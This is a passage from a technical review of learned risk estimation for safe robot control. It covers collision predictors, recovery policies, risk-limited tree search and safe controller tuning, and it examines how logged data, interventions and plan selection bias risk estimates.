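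The method depends on the networks disagreeing in dangerous, unfamiliar places. Dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty, and there was time to use only five networks on the real robots. The prediction covers only 1.5 to 2 seconds, and nothing accounts for the risk after that.

### Later collision predictors

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation*, predicted the probability that the car would have crashed by each future step. In a simulated hallway, this worked much better than predicting the distance the car would travel, probably because a separate label for each step shows when the crash happened. Adding a bootstrapped estimate for the time after the last action made little difference when the model looked 16 steps (8 metres) ahead, but a model that looked only one step ahead learned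 nothing without it.

A real model car then learned to drive around an office floor from four hours of its own driving. It travelled 52.4 metres on average before crashing. Double Q-learning, a standard method that learns expected total reward, averaged 7.2 metres with the same data, and a random policy averaged 3.4. This is a large improvement, but at 1.2 metres per second the car still crashed about every 44 seconds.

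*BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) applied the approach outdoors. A wheeled robot drove semi-randomly for 42 hours and labelled its own data, using a laser scanner to detect nearby obstacles in the city and motion sensors to detect sudden stops off-road. Its network predicted collisions, bumps and future positions from a camera image and a plan, so the planner didn't need a separate model of the robot's motion.

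In a city test, the learned controller reached the goal in all 25 runs, as did a controller that used a laser scanner. The test therefore shows no advantage in avoiding collisions, although the learned controller chose smoother ground. Its advantage was clearer off-road, where the laser-based controller sometimes treated tall grass as a wall and failed to move the robot.

In one new area, the robot collided in every trial. After training on three more hours of data from that area, it succeeded in every trial. A network trained on those three hours alone failed in most trials, so the older data helped. The tests included no moving cars or pedestrians, and the approach is suitable only for robots that can safely hit things while they learn.

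Human takeovers can replace some of those collisions. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) trained a sidewalk robot to predict which actions would make its human monitor disengage the autonomy, and to avoid them. It outperformed imitation learning and other reinforcement learning methods. Companies already record these takeovers when they test autonomous machines. However, the label reflects the monitor's judgement, so an unnecessary takeover counts as a failure.

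More recent work predicts distances as well as collisions. *MonoMPC* (2025) estimates the mean and variance of the smallest clearance along a planned sequence, using a depth map computed from one camera image. If the mean is 0.5 metres, the standard deviation is 0.25 metres and the errors follow a normal distribution, the collision risk is 2.3%. This variance describes noise, such as errors in the depth map, so it doesn't replace the disagreement between networks that Kahn and colleagues used.

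*Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) adds earlier images so that the prediction can include obstacles that have left the camera's view. It trains the collision model first, then freezes it while a policy learns from it. If the collision model weren't frozen, training could reduce the predicted risk by changing that model instead of improving the robot's motion.

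### Switching to a recovery policy

All these controllers include risk in the same objective as the task. *Recovery RL* separates risk from the task. A task policy, trained only for reward, proposes an action, and the safety critic estimates the discounted risk of taking it. If the estimate exceeds a tolerance, a recovery policy chooses the action instead.

The switch creates a problem for learning. If the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy brakes instead, the record contains only the braking, so the task policy never learns what its proposal led to. The algorithm stores the proposed action with the outcome of the recovery action, as if proposing to hit the wall had caused the car to brake. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded.

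The recovery policy can be a network trained to choose low-risk actions, or an MPC controller with a learned dynamics model. The MPC version ignores the task and looks for the plan with the lowest sum of predicted risks:

$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H}}\; \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{H} \hat Q_{\text{risk}}(\hat s_{t+i},a_{t+i})\right]$$

Here $\hat Q_{\text{risk}}$ is the critic and $\hat s$ is a simulated state. The sum isn't a probability, because one likely failure raises the critic's estimate at several earlier steps and so counts several times. The controller can use the sum to compare plans, but not to check whether a plan's risk is within a tolerance.

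The experiments measured the ratio of successes to violations during training. Across six simulated tasks, this ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The MPC version did much better than the network version when a robot had to pull one block out from among others without toppling any. The paper suggests that planning compensates for some of the critic's errors. On a real surgical robot, the ratio was about three times that of the next best method, but each method had only three runs. The robot used the network version, so the evidence for the benefit of MPC recovery comes entirely from simulation.

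The critic and the recovery policy need examples of violations before the task policy starts to learn. For the block task, the offline dataset contained 20,000 steps, including 363 violating states. A dataset of 1,000 steps also worked well, but performance fell sharply with smaller datasets.

A correct warning doesn't help if the recovery policy can't prevent the failure. In the block task with MPC recovery, the recovery policy was already active in 98% of violations. This may be partly because, with a discount factor of 0.85 and a tolerance of 0.35, even a perfect critic would trigger recovery no more than six steps before a certain failure. When the simulation also included a moving obstacle, recovery was active in only 27% of violations, so the critic had missed most of them. On the real robot, recovery was never active when a violation occurred.

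### Keeping a tree search within a risk limit

A search tree has a branch for each action and each possible outcome, so unlike a fixed plan, it allows a different action after each outcome. Monte Carlo tree search builds the tree gradually, exploring the most promising branches further and estimating the value of the states where the tree ends.

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, added a risk estimate to this search. Their algorithm, RAlph, stores the observed failure frequency of each state after training episodes, using every-visit Monte-Carlo estimation. At each decision it builds a tree and chooses action probabilities that maximise the expected reward subject to

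$$\sum_{h} x_h\, r_h \le \Delta$$

Here $x_h$ is the probability of reaching end point h of the tree, and Δ is the tolerance. The value $r_h$ is 1 if h is a failure and the stored risk otherwise. The sum therefore combines the risk within the planned steps and beyond them, like the total risk R(u) in the previous section. Unlike R(u), it applies to a reactive policy instead of a fixed plan.

The best policy may be random. If a fast route has a risk of 20% and a slow one has none, a controller with a tolerance of 10% can take the fast route half the time.

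The tolerance also has to change as the run proceeds. In an example from the paper, the tolerance is 60% and an action leads to failure half the time. If r is the risk after surviving that action, the total risk of failure is 0.5 + 0.5r, so r can be at most 20%. A controller that kept the 60% tolerance after surviving would have a total risk of up to 80%.

Brázdil and colleagues compared RAlph with an earlier tree search that had no learned predictions. In a simulated gambling task with a tolerance of 5%, RAlph failed in 3.5% of 1,000 episodes and the earlier method in 23.4%. In a maze with about 6.5 million states and a tolerance of 10%, RAlph failed in 6.2% of episodes, while the earlier method ran out of time.

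RAlph needs the exact probability of every outcome, which is available in a game but rarely for a machine. Its table also has a separate entry for each state. If the tree contains no policy within the tolerance, RAlph raises the tolerance to the lowest risk it can find, so the tolerance isn't a hard limit.

Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, use a critic to prune the tree while it grows. The search removes an action if the cost already incurred on the way to it, plus the predicted cost from there on, exceeds a limit:

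$$C_{\text{path}} + \gamma^t\,\hat Q_C(s_t,a_t) > \hat c$$

This rule is stricter than RAlph's, which keeps a risky branch if the search is unlikely to reach it. It also limits the expected discounted cost instead of the probability of failure.

The critic is an ensemble that learns by bootstrapping in an accurate simulator before deployment. The tree search uses a faster, cruder simulator. In one test, the crude simulator left out a wind that could push the agent into forbidden squares. The critic had learned about the wind, though at slightly the wrong strength, and the agent took another route without violations. An earlier method that estimated costs with the crude simulator sometimes took the windy route.

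In a second task, a rover had to find valuable rocks with a limited number of measurements. The new method used about 1,000 search iterations per decision and earned more reward than the earlier method did with about a million. These counts don't include the computation needed to train the critic and evaluate it at every expansion. The constraint only limited the number of measurements, so the result is better evidence of efficient planning under a limit than of safety.

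If the critics disagree too much about an action, the search ignores their prediction and keeps the action. Disagreement can therefore let a dangerous action through, whereas Kahn and colleagues treated it as a reason for caution. With a strict threshold for disagreement, the search ignored most predictions and the agent exceeded its cost limit. The agent stayed within the cost limit when the threshold was looser.

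### Learning which controller settings are safe

Past experience can also show which controller settings are safe. A learning algorithm can adjust an MPC controller's settings, such as the mass in its model or the distance it keeps from a limit, to improve performance, but a bad adjustment can make the next run unsafe.

Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2022), in *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes*, restrict these adjustments as follows:

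1. Run a complete episode with the current settings θ.
2. Record the lowest safety margin of the episode for each constraint.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the settings and margins of all episodes so far. This is a statistical model that predicts a mean margin μ(θ) for untried settings, with a standard deviation σ(θ) that grows away from the tried ones.
4. Calculate the adjustment that ordinary learning would make, and choose the nearest settings that are probably safe.

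For a required probability of 90%, "probably safe" means that every constraint satisfies

$$\mu(\theta) - 1.28\,\sigma(\theta) \ge 0$$

A predicted margin of 0.3 metres passes if its standard deviation is 0.2 metres, but fails if the standard deviation is 0.3 metres. The 90% requirement applies to each constraint separately, so the probability that five independent constraints all hold could be only 59%.

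Airaldi and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor in wind, whose MPC model started with errors of about 20%. The algorithm could adjust the strength of gravity, the thrust coefficient and the distance kept from the constraints. Over 50 episodes, two versions of the method had 57% and 64% fewer unsafe episodes than ordinary learning. One version started without data, and the other with five results from earlier simulations. The performance of both versions also improved faster, probably because violations counted as costs.

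Each episode provides only one data point per constraint. This avoids correlated labels from the same run, but it also makes the method better suited to tuning a few settings than the thousands of parameters in a neural network. The margin must depend only on the settings, so each episode has to repeat the same task from the same start. Early on, when the controller is least well tuned, the data may not support any settings at the 90% level. The algorithm then lowers the required probability until some pass, so protection is weakest at this stage.

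In *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2025), the safety condition is part of the MPC problem itself. The controller draws 32 random disturbances and simulates one step with each. For every resulting state x′, the safety margin m must satisfy

$$m(x') \ge (1-\kappa)\,m(x)$$

PECTS uses a similar condition with a fixed factor of 0.95. Here, reinforcement learning adjusts κ for each constraint, as well as a terminal cost that accounts for what happens after the single simulated step. The 32 disturbances could come from historical records, which would be another way to use past experience.

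On a small linear system, this one-step controller performed about as well as a 12-step MPC controller, with similar violation rates (0.10% and 0.08%), and used almost 100 times less computing time. However, the dynamics were known exactly, and the number of samples, 32, was chosen by trial and error. By the paper's formula for convex problems, keeping the risk of a 30-step episode below 1% with 99% confidence would take about 40,000 samples per decision. The formula is conservative, but the theory does not guarantee the good results with 32 samples, which come from one test system.

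### What each arrangement needs

| Arrangement | Dynamics model | Separate accurate simulator | Examples of failure | Fallback controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction, Kahn and colleagues | Only for the robot's own motion | No | Yes, with images and actions | No, the robot slows down |
| Recovery policy, *Recovery RL* | Only for the MPC version, learned | No | Yes, before task learning | Yes, learned |
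| Risk-limited tree, Brázdil and colleagues | Yes, with exact probabilities | No | Yes, from training episodes | No |
| Pruned tree, Parthasarathy and colleagues | Yes, can be crude | Yes | Yes, simulated | No |
| Safe settings, Airaldi and colleagues | Yes, can be inaccurate | No | Useful but not essential | No, but known safe settings help |
| Barrier constraint, Airaldi and colleagues | Yes, with sampled disturbances | No | Not for the constraint itself | No |

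Direct prediction is attractive for a small robot that can bump into things at low speed, because the robot can collect and label its own failures. A surgical robot or a full-sized car can't learn that way, so its failures have to come from a simulator or supervised demonstrations, unless a measured safety margin lets the controller learn from runs that stayed safe. A recovery policy is worth adding only if some action can still prevent the failure when the warning comes. Engineers can test this separately from the critic's accuracy.

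## What makes the estimates wrong, and in which direction?

All these controllers depend on risk estimates that can be systematically too low or too high. Some errors come from the algorithm. Discounting makes failures far in the future look less likely, and training on mostly unsafe examples makes all failures look more likely. Other errors come from how people collect the data and how the planner uses the estimates, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove them.

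### Data from an older policy

A warehouse robot used to drive through a doorway at full speed and hit the frame in 8% of runs. Its new controller slows down first and hits the frame in 1%. If the log contains 900 old runs and 100 new ones, the Monte-Carlo estimate is 7.3%, far too high for the new controller. If the robot had switched from slow to fast instead, the estimate would be 1.7% for a controller that hits the frame in 8% of runs.

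Deleting the old runs removes this bias but leaves only 100 runs. Importance weights keep the old runs and count each one according to how much more likely it is under the new policy. The starting states and the transition rule are the same for both policies, so they cancel, and only the action probabilities remain:

$$W(\tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

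The average of W times the failure label is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's risk if the old policy had some chance of taking any action that the new one might take.

The weight of an old run is a product of one factor per step, so it varies more widely as runs get longer. Suppose there are two actions at every step, and the old policy chose each half the time while the new one chooses the first 80% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.6 or 0.4. The average factor is 1, but the average squared factor is 1.36, so the average squared weight after T steps is $1.36^T$. That is 22 after 10 steps and nearly 5 million after 50. A thousand old runs of 10 steps therefore give about as much information as 46 runs of the new policy, and a thousand old runs of 50 steps give almost none. A typical 50-step run, with 25 of each action, has a weight of about 0.00001, so most estimates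 from such a log are far too low and a few are far too high.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) calls this growth the "curse of horizon". It also occurs in two common variants, one that weights each step's signal only by the ratios up to that step and one that divides by the sum of the weights. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the squared error of the first variant can grow like $2^T$, and that the second can need about $2^T$ trajectories to reduce its error by a constant factor. Another approach replaces the product with a single ratio that measures how much more often the new policy visits a state, but this ratio also has to be estimated from data. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that neither this approach nor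 the step-by-step weighting is guaranteed to reduce the variance for runs of finite length.

Trajectory weights work especially poorly with MPC. Without added randomness, the controller always takes the same action in a given state, so any past run that contains even one different action has a weight of zero. Most researchers therefore learn from single steps by bootstrapping, which doesn't need these weights.

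Estimates can be wrong when the policy that collects the data differs from the policy being evaluated. TD-MPC2, a widely used method, plans a few steps ahead and adds a learned terminal value. Its planner collects the data, but the terminal value describes a separate learned policy. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this value with the reward the policy actually earned. The value was 15% too high in a simple hopping task and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61 action variables. If the planner always avoids the states the learned policy would visit, no new data correct the inflated values there. Lin and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping the learned policy close to the planner's recorded actions. This took fewer than ten lines of code and improved performance, but it also limits how far the policy can depart from past behaviour. They studied reward,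 but a risk estimate learned in the same way could be too low for the same reason.

### Runs that ended too early

Many recorded runs stop before failing or finishing, because a time limit expired or the battery ran out. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, calls this truncation and distinguishes it from termination, where a run ends because of the state it reached. If a log doesn't record which of the two happened, a truncated run looks safe.

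Suppose that 1,000 runs start from the same state and would each last two minutes. In each minute, 10% of the runs still going fail, so the true risk is 19%. In the first minute, 100 runs fail. The recording then stops for 450 of the 900 survivors, chosen at random, and 45 of the other 450 fail in the second minute. The estimate depends on what happens to the truncated runs:

| Treatment of the truncated runs | Calculation | Estimated risk |
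|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 145 / 1,000 | 14.5% |
| Drop them | 145 / 550 | 26.4% |
| Bootstrap at the cut | (145 + 450 × 0.10) / 1,000 | 19% |
| Survival analysis | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 | 19% |

Dropping the truncated runs makes the risk estimate too high because it removes only runs that survived the first minute and keeps all the early failures.

Bootstrapping gives each truncated run the critic's estimate for its last recorded state. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the same method for rewards. The method works only if the critic is accurate at the last recorded state. If the critic outputs zero there, the estimate goes back to 14.5%.

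Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death. It calls the truncated runs right-censored: as *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) explains, the record contains either the time of the event or the time of the cut, but not both. The method estimates the risk of each interval from the runs that were still under observation when it began, and then multiplies the chances of survival:

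$$\mathbf{P}(\text{failure within } K \text{ intervals}) = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{K}\left(1 - \frac{d_k}{n_k}\right)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of runs under observation at the start of interval k, and $d_k$ is the number that fail during it. The method uses every run for as long as it lasted and needs no critic. But it can't estimate risk beyond the length of the longest run, and calculating the risk separately for each state would need many runs per state. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) addresses the second problem with a network whose predictions have to agree from one step to the next, much as in bootstrapping.

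Whether a run is cut short also has to be unrelated to its danger, given what the log records. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) calls this assumption conditionally independent censoring. It fails when operators stop the runs that look worst. In the example, suppose the 450 truncated runs had a risk of 18% in the second minute and the others 2%. The true risk is still 19%, but survival analysis gives 11.8%. Bootstrapping can correct this if the recorded state includes what led the operator to stop the run and some runs continued from similar states.

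### Failures that someone prevented

Suppose 1,000 cars approach an icy bend, and 30% of them would leave the road without intervention. A safety filter brakes in time to save nine out of ten of those. The log then contains 30 failures, so the estimated risk is 3%. That estimate is correct for the policy with its filter, but ten times too low for the policy alone. If the filter's critic learns from this log, and the filter intervenes only when the estimated risk exceeds 10%, the filter will stop braking at the bend and the failure rate will return to 30%.

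A log full of successful interventions can make a critic that correctly estimates the risk without intervention appear to overestimate it. An engineer who checks the critic against that log may then lower estimates that were already correct. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* describes the equivalent in medicine, where an effective treatment lowers the number of deaths, so a correct model of the risk without treatment appears to predict too many.

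*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured a severe case in driving world models, which are learned dynamics models that generate video of the road ahead. Their usual training data contain almost no crashes, partly because human drivers resolve most conflicts in time. The researchers had three models continue dashcam videos of 100 real crashes from half a second before the impact. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a crash in 9% and 12% of the scenes. In the others, the car often slowed down, contrary to its prescribed path, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished. A third model, trained on accident videos as well as ordinary driving, generated a crash in 86%.

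This model also predicted crashes in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the same dashcam collection, compared with 2% for the other two models. On a standard set of ordinary driving scenes, no model exceeded 1%. If one moment in 10,000 comes half a second before a crash, a model with this detection rate and a false alarm rate of only 1% predicts more than 100 crashes that don't happen for each one it predicts correctly. Accident videos provided about half the training data, so the frequency of crashes in the model's output can't be used as a probability without recalibration.

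The researchers also recorded six trials of a van approaching a pedestrian dummy, and used the models to choose between driving on and braking. The new model resulted in a decision to brake at all 30 moments when the dummy was crossing, compared with only 30% of them for Vista. The new model also resulted in an unnecessary decision to brake at 3 of 30 earlier moments, all just before the dummy moved.

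Most machines have no collection of crash videos to learn from. An easier remedy is to label each human takeover as a failure, as *LaND* did. *ValueFormer* (2026) added such labels to manual ones to train a robot critic, using 134 runs with 333 takeovers. At the same false-alarm rate, the share of mistakes that the critic flagged before the operator reacted rose from 35% to 95%, and the median warning time doubled to 2.4 seconds. However, the test measured agreement with the operator, not whether a failure would have followed. Labeling unnecessary takeovers as failures makes the estimated risk too high.

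To try to separate necessary interventions from unnecessary ones, developers can simulate what would have happened without the takeover. Waymo did this for its test drivers' interventions in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). It warns that such simulations can't establish exactly what would have happened, because other road users might have reacted differently.

At a minimum, the log should record when the filter acted and which action it executed. A critic that takes the action as an input then learns only that braking at the bend is safe. It still has no examples of driving on. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* similarly recommends that hospital models predict the outcome under a specified treatment, ideally using data from randomised trials. The equivalent for a safety filter is to switch it off at random, which is acceptable in a simulator but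 rarely on a road.

### Choosing the luckiest plan

Suppose an MPC controller compares 500 plans, each with a true risk of 5%, by simulating each plan 20 times. The probability that a plan gets through 20 independent rollouts without a violation is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. About 179 plans therefore have an estimated risk of zero, and the controller executes one of them. Every estimate was unbiased before the controller chose a plan, but the estimate for the chosen plan is almost certain to be 0%, although its true risk is 5%.

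The general reason is short. Let $R_j$ be the true risk of plan j and $\hat R_j$ its estimate. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for the plan that is truly safest, and the latter is right on average. Therefore

$$\mathbf{E}\left[\min_j \hat R_j\right] \le \min_j R_j$$

Smith and Winkler described this effect in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse, as *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) recounts.

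Unless all the plans are equally risky, errors in the risk estimates can make the controller choose a riskier plan as well as report the wrong risk. Suppose 50 of the 500 plans have a risk of 1% and the other 450 still have a risk of 5%. About 41 of the safer plans and 161 of the riskier ones show no violation, so a controller that picks at random among those plans takes a riskier one 80% of the time.

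*Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the right correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to find the best option or estimate its value. A controller with a chance constraint needs to estimate the value, and there are two standard ways to do that.

One remedy is to simulate the chosen plan again with fresh random samples and ignore the first results. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) recommends such an independent check for optimised clinical trial designs. If 90 new rollouts contain no violation, the controller can rule out a risk of 5% or more with 99% confidence. The check brings the total to 10,090 rollouts, but it takes extra time and the plan may fail it. If the controller moves on to the next plan after each failure, it can again choose one that looks safe only by luck. If all 500 plans have a 5% risk, about five of them would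 pass the check.

The other way is to demand enough evidence for every plan at once. A union bound uses the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. A plan with a risk of 5% or more gets through n rollouts without a violation with probability at most $0.95^n$. For 500 plans, the probability that any such plan does so is at most

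$$500 \times 0.95^n \le 0.01$$

which requires n = 211. If the controller accepts only plans with 211 clean rollouts, it can choose freely among them with 99% confidence that the risk is below 5%. This takes 105,500 rollouts, more than ten times as many as the fresh check. The requirement grows slowly with the number of plans, to 256 rollouts each for 5,000 plans, and the controller may use the same simulated disturbances for all of them. It does reject many good plans, since a plan with a true risk of 1% has only a 12% chance of 211 clean rollouts.

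The bound also requires the 500 plans to be fixed before the rollouts. The cross-entropy method and MPPI don't meet this requirement, so the fresh check is simpler to use with them.

### States missing from the record

Fresh rollouts remove errors that come from chance in the simulation. They don't help if the critic is wrong about the state where a plan ends, because the critic returns the same wrong value every time.

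A critic's errors are usually largest in states that no recorded run visited, and a planner that looks for low estimated risk tends to choose plans that end in those states because the critic has underestimated their risk. Suppose 100 plans end in familiar states with a true risk of 6%, where the critic's error has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Another 100 end in unfamiliar states with a true risk of 15%, where the standard deviation is 5 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate in each group is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the true risk. This puts the lowest estimate at about 3.5% for the familiar states and 2.5% for the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will often choose a plan with a 15% risk.

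An ensemble of critics can counter this. If the planner used the highest estimate from five independent critics, the lowest value among the unfamiliar plans would be about 13%, and the planner would stay with the familiar ones. Real critics give less protection because they learn from the same log and share many errors. SAVED requires plans to end near recorded states, which does not depend on critics disagreeing but also rules out safe new routes.

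Disagreement between networks indicates a lack of data, which isn't the same as danger. *BCPPO* (2026), which uses disagreement between cost critics, states that it doesn't prove an action unsafe and treats it only as a reason for caution. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested what happens when a planner uses it as the only measure of risk. A simulated robot with a laser scanner had to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. An MPC planner compared 50 plans of ten steps, and Wang added different risk penalties to its cost. The table gives the collision rate over 200 episodes:

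| Penalty | None | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between dynamics models | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past outcomes | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Smallest predicted distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The correlation between disagreement and closeness to a collision was below 0.15. The penalty drove the robot towards predictable places, which weren't necessarily safe.

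The rise from 26% to 34% may be chance, since it is less than two standard errors if we treat the episodes as independent, but the benefit of the collision predictor is clear. Without a penalty, the planner's cost contained only the distance to the goal. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement is a poor substitute for a risk estimate. It doesn't test the more common use, in which the planner adds disagreement to a risk estimate.

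### Model errors that grow

A dynamics model applies its own prediction as the input for the next step, so an early error carries over. Let ε be the largest error in a single step, and let L be the largest factor by which one step can magnify the difference between two states. The error after H steps is then at most

$$\varepsilon\left(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}\right) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

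*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth. With an error of 1 centimetre per step, the limit on the accumulated error after 30 steps is 10 centimetres for L = 0.9, 30 centimetres for L = 1 and 1.6 metres for L = 1.1. Small errors grow when a robot balances on one leg, but errors in a car's speed can shrink as it brakes to a halt. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) studied simulated and real systems and found that the system's own dynamics influenced the size and shape of these errors more than any other factor.

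Such errors can raise or lower the estimated risk of a plan chosen without the model, but planning with the model favours the errors that lower it. For example, if the model overstates tyre grip in one kind of bend, fast plans through that bend will score best. Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it as a case where one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that, if the planner may choose any policy, including ones that change over time, such a pair exists for every model whose ranking of policies differs from the true one, except in the trivial case where all policies are equally good. The theorem doesn't establish whether a planner will find the pair or how much harm it would do. The paper also derives a planning horizon that rules out reversals larger than a chosen size.

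*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured how optimistic the plans were in one simulated navigation task. The predicted return of the executed plans exceeded the actual return by 2.05 to 2.19 points with a horizon of 10 steps, and by 2.41 to 2.56 points with a horizon of 30. The gap was about the same whether the planner used derivatives or random sampling. Much of it probably came from the terminal value, which the researchers had deliberately fitted to better-than-average outcomes, so model exploitation can explain only part of the gap.

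A shorter horizon limits how much the model's errors accumulate, but makes the estimate depend more on the stored risk. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) instead trains the model to reduce its errors several steps ahead, which requires simulating several steps for each training example.

Neither method helps when the world changes after training. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a model on images of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement within an ensemble stayed low there because all its networks had learned from the same data and made the same mistake. One of the filters that failed to prevent a collision came from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) and used this kind of signal. That paper acknowledges that its filter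 can become unreliable and adds a rule for halting the robot, which helps only if the robot can halt safely.

Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with the next observation. The recent errors determine the radius of a region around the next predicted state, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in that region. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew, the region expanded and the filter steered away in time. While the predictions are accurate, the region stays small and the filter rarely interferes. However, the filter can react only after an error has occurred, so if the first error happens right next to an obstacle, it may react too late.

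### The cost of deliberate pessimism

Most of these errors make risk look too low once a planner chooses between plans, so many designers push the estimates up. Zheng and colleagues did this by penalising overestimates of clearance more heavily than underestimates. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest prediction from an ensemble of cost critics. Taking the highest prediction biases the estimate upward, which is the reverse of the optimizer's curse. If a plan has a true risk of 5% and five critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, their highest estimate averages 7.3%, and a controller with a tolerance of 6% will usually reject the plan even though its true risk is acceptable.

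Pessimistic risk estimates don't prevent every failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trained a critic to overestimate the probability of failure, but failures still occurred even with the tolerance for failure set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured what strictness costs. A planner had to steer a ball through a simulated maze with a block at a random position, and a filter replaced dangerous actions with braking. The filter didn't use the camera images directly, but a list of numbers that a network, called an encoder, computed from the images and the ball's motion. They compared three encoders. One learned only to predict what happens next, another learned this together with safety labels, and the third learned from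 safety labels alone. They set each filter's threshold to accept a chosen share of the dangerous actions, and counted how many safe actions it refused:

| Dangerous actions accepted (target) | Prediction only | Prediction and safety | Safety only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2% | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 64% | 28% |

At the 2% level, the planner reached 39% of the reachable goals with the first filter, 32% with the second and 72% with the third. Without a filter it also reached 72%, but 48% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block. The third filter reduced this to 7%, and the first two, which are more restrictive, reduced it to 4% and 1%.

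The first two filters rejected so many actions because their encoders had lost most of the information about the block. A safe scene and a dangerous one then had almost the same encoding, so the filter could reject the dangerous action only by rejecting the safe one too. Being strict didn't fully make up for the missing information. The first filter accepted about 2% of all dangerous actions, as intended, but 15% of those that were dangerous because of the block. A better input can therefore help more than a stricter threshold, although this evidence comes from a single maze and 150 episodes per filter.

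An estimate that is too high also persists, because the controller avoids the state and gathers no new data there, whereas one that is too low is corrected by the failures that occur when the controller visits the state. Suppose a corridor has a true risk of 1%, and a robot that tolerates a risk of up to 5% estimates it from ten runs. There is about a 10% chance that at least one run fails, which puts the estimate at 10% or more, and the robot never uses the corridor again.

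To avoid this, *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects data with a separate policy, which accepts an action if an optimistic estimate of its cost is within the limit. Uncertainty therefore makes the agent more willing to try an action. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real machine some of those trials will end in failure. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), looser risk thresholds let the agent cover more of the state space, but the loosest ones were catastrophic for safety during exploration.

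Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine optimism and pessimism. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that already satisfies the constraint. It trains a second policy in a learned model, with a bonus for states where an ensemble of models disagrees. On the real system, it predicts the future cost of taking the second policy's next action and then following the cautious policy. The prediction adds a penalty for disagreement to the cost of every step:

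$$c(s,a) + \lambda\,\sigma(s,a)$$

Here c is the cost, σ is the disagreement and λ sets the degree of pessimism. If the cost so far plus this prediction reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. As the models improve, σ shrinks and the cautious policy takes over less often.

In a simulated task of swinging up a pole, larger values of λ kept the cost within the limit and earned only somewhat less reward than smaller values. An intermediate exploration bonus worked best, because the agent explored too little with a small bonus and gave up too much reward with a large one. On a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy over five repetitions, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. The cautious policy came from a simulator in this experiment and from about ten minutes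 of recorded driving in a second one. The method needs such a policy as a safe fallback while its estimates are still poor.

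## What can be guaranteed, and under which assumptions?

A promise of safety "with high probability" can mean that the risk estimate is accurate, that each plan meets its risk tolerance, or that the whole operation is safe. Neither of the first two claims implies the next, though people often confuse them. A controller can estimate a plan's risk at 20%, correct to within one percentage point, and still carry out the plan because it has no safer one. It can also keep every plan within a 1% tolerance and still be more likely than not to crash over a long operation, because the risk accumulates.

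### From one plan to the whole operation

Suppose a delivery robot's day consists of 100 segments, each with an independent 1% risk of a collision. The chance of finishing the day without a collision is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, so the robot has a 63% chance of at least one collision. To keep the risk for the whole day at 1%, the risk of each segment would have to be about 0.01%.

The segments have to be ones the robot actually executes. An MPC controller executes only the first action of each plan, and that action may account for almost none of the plan's 1% risk or nearly all of it.

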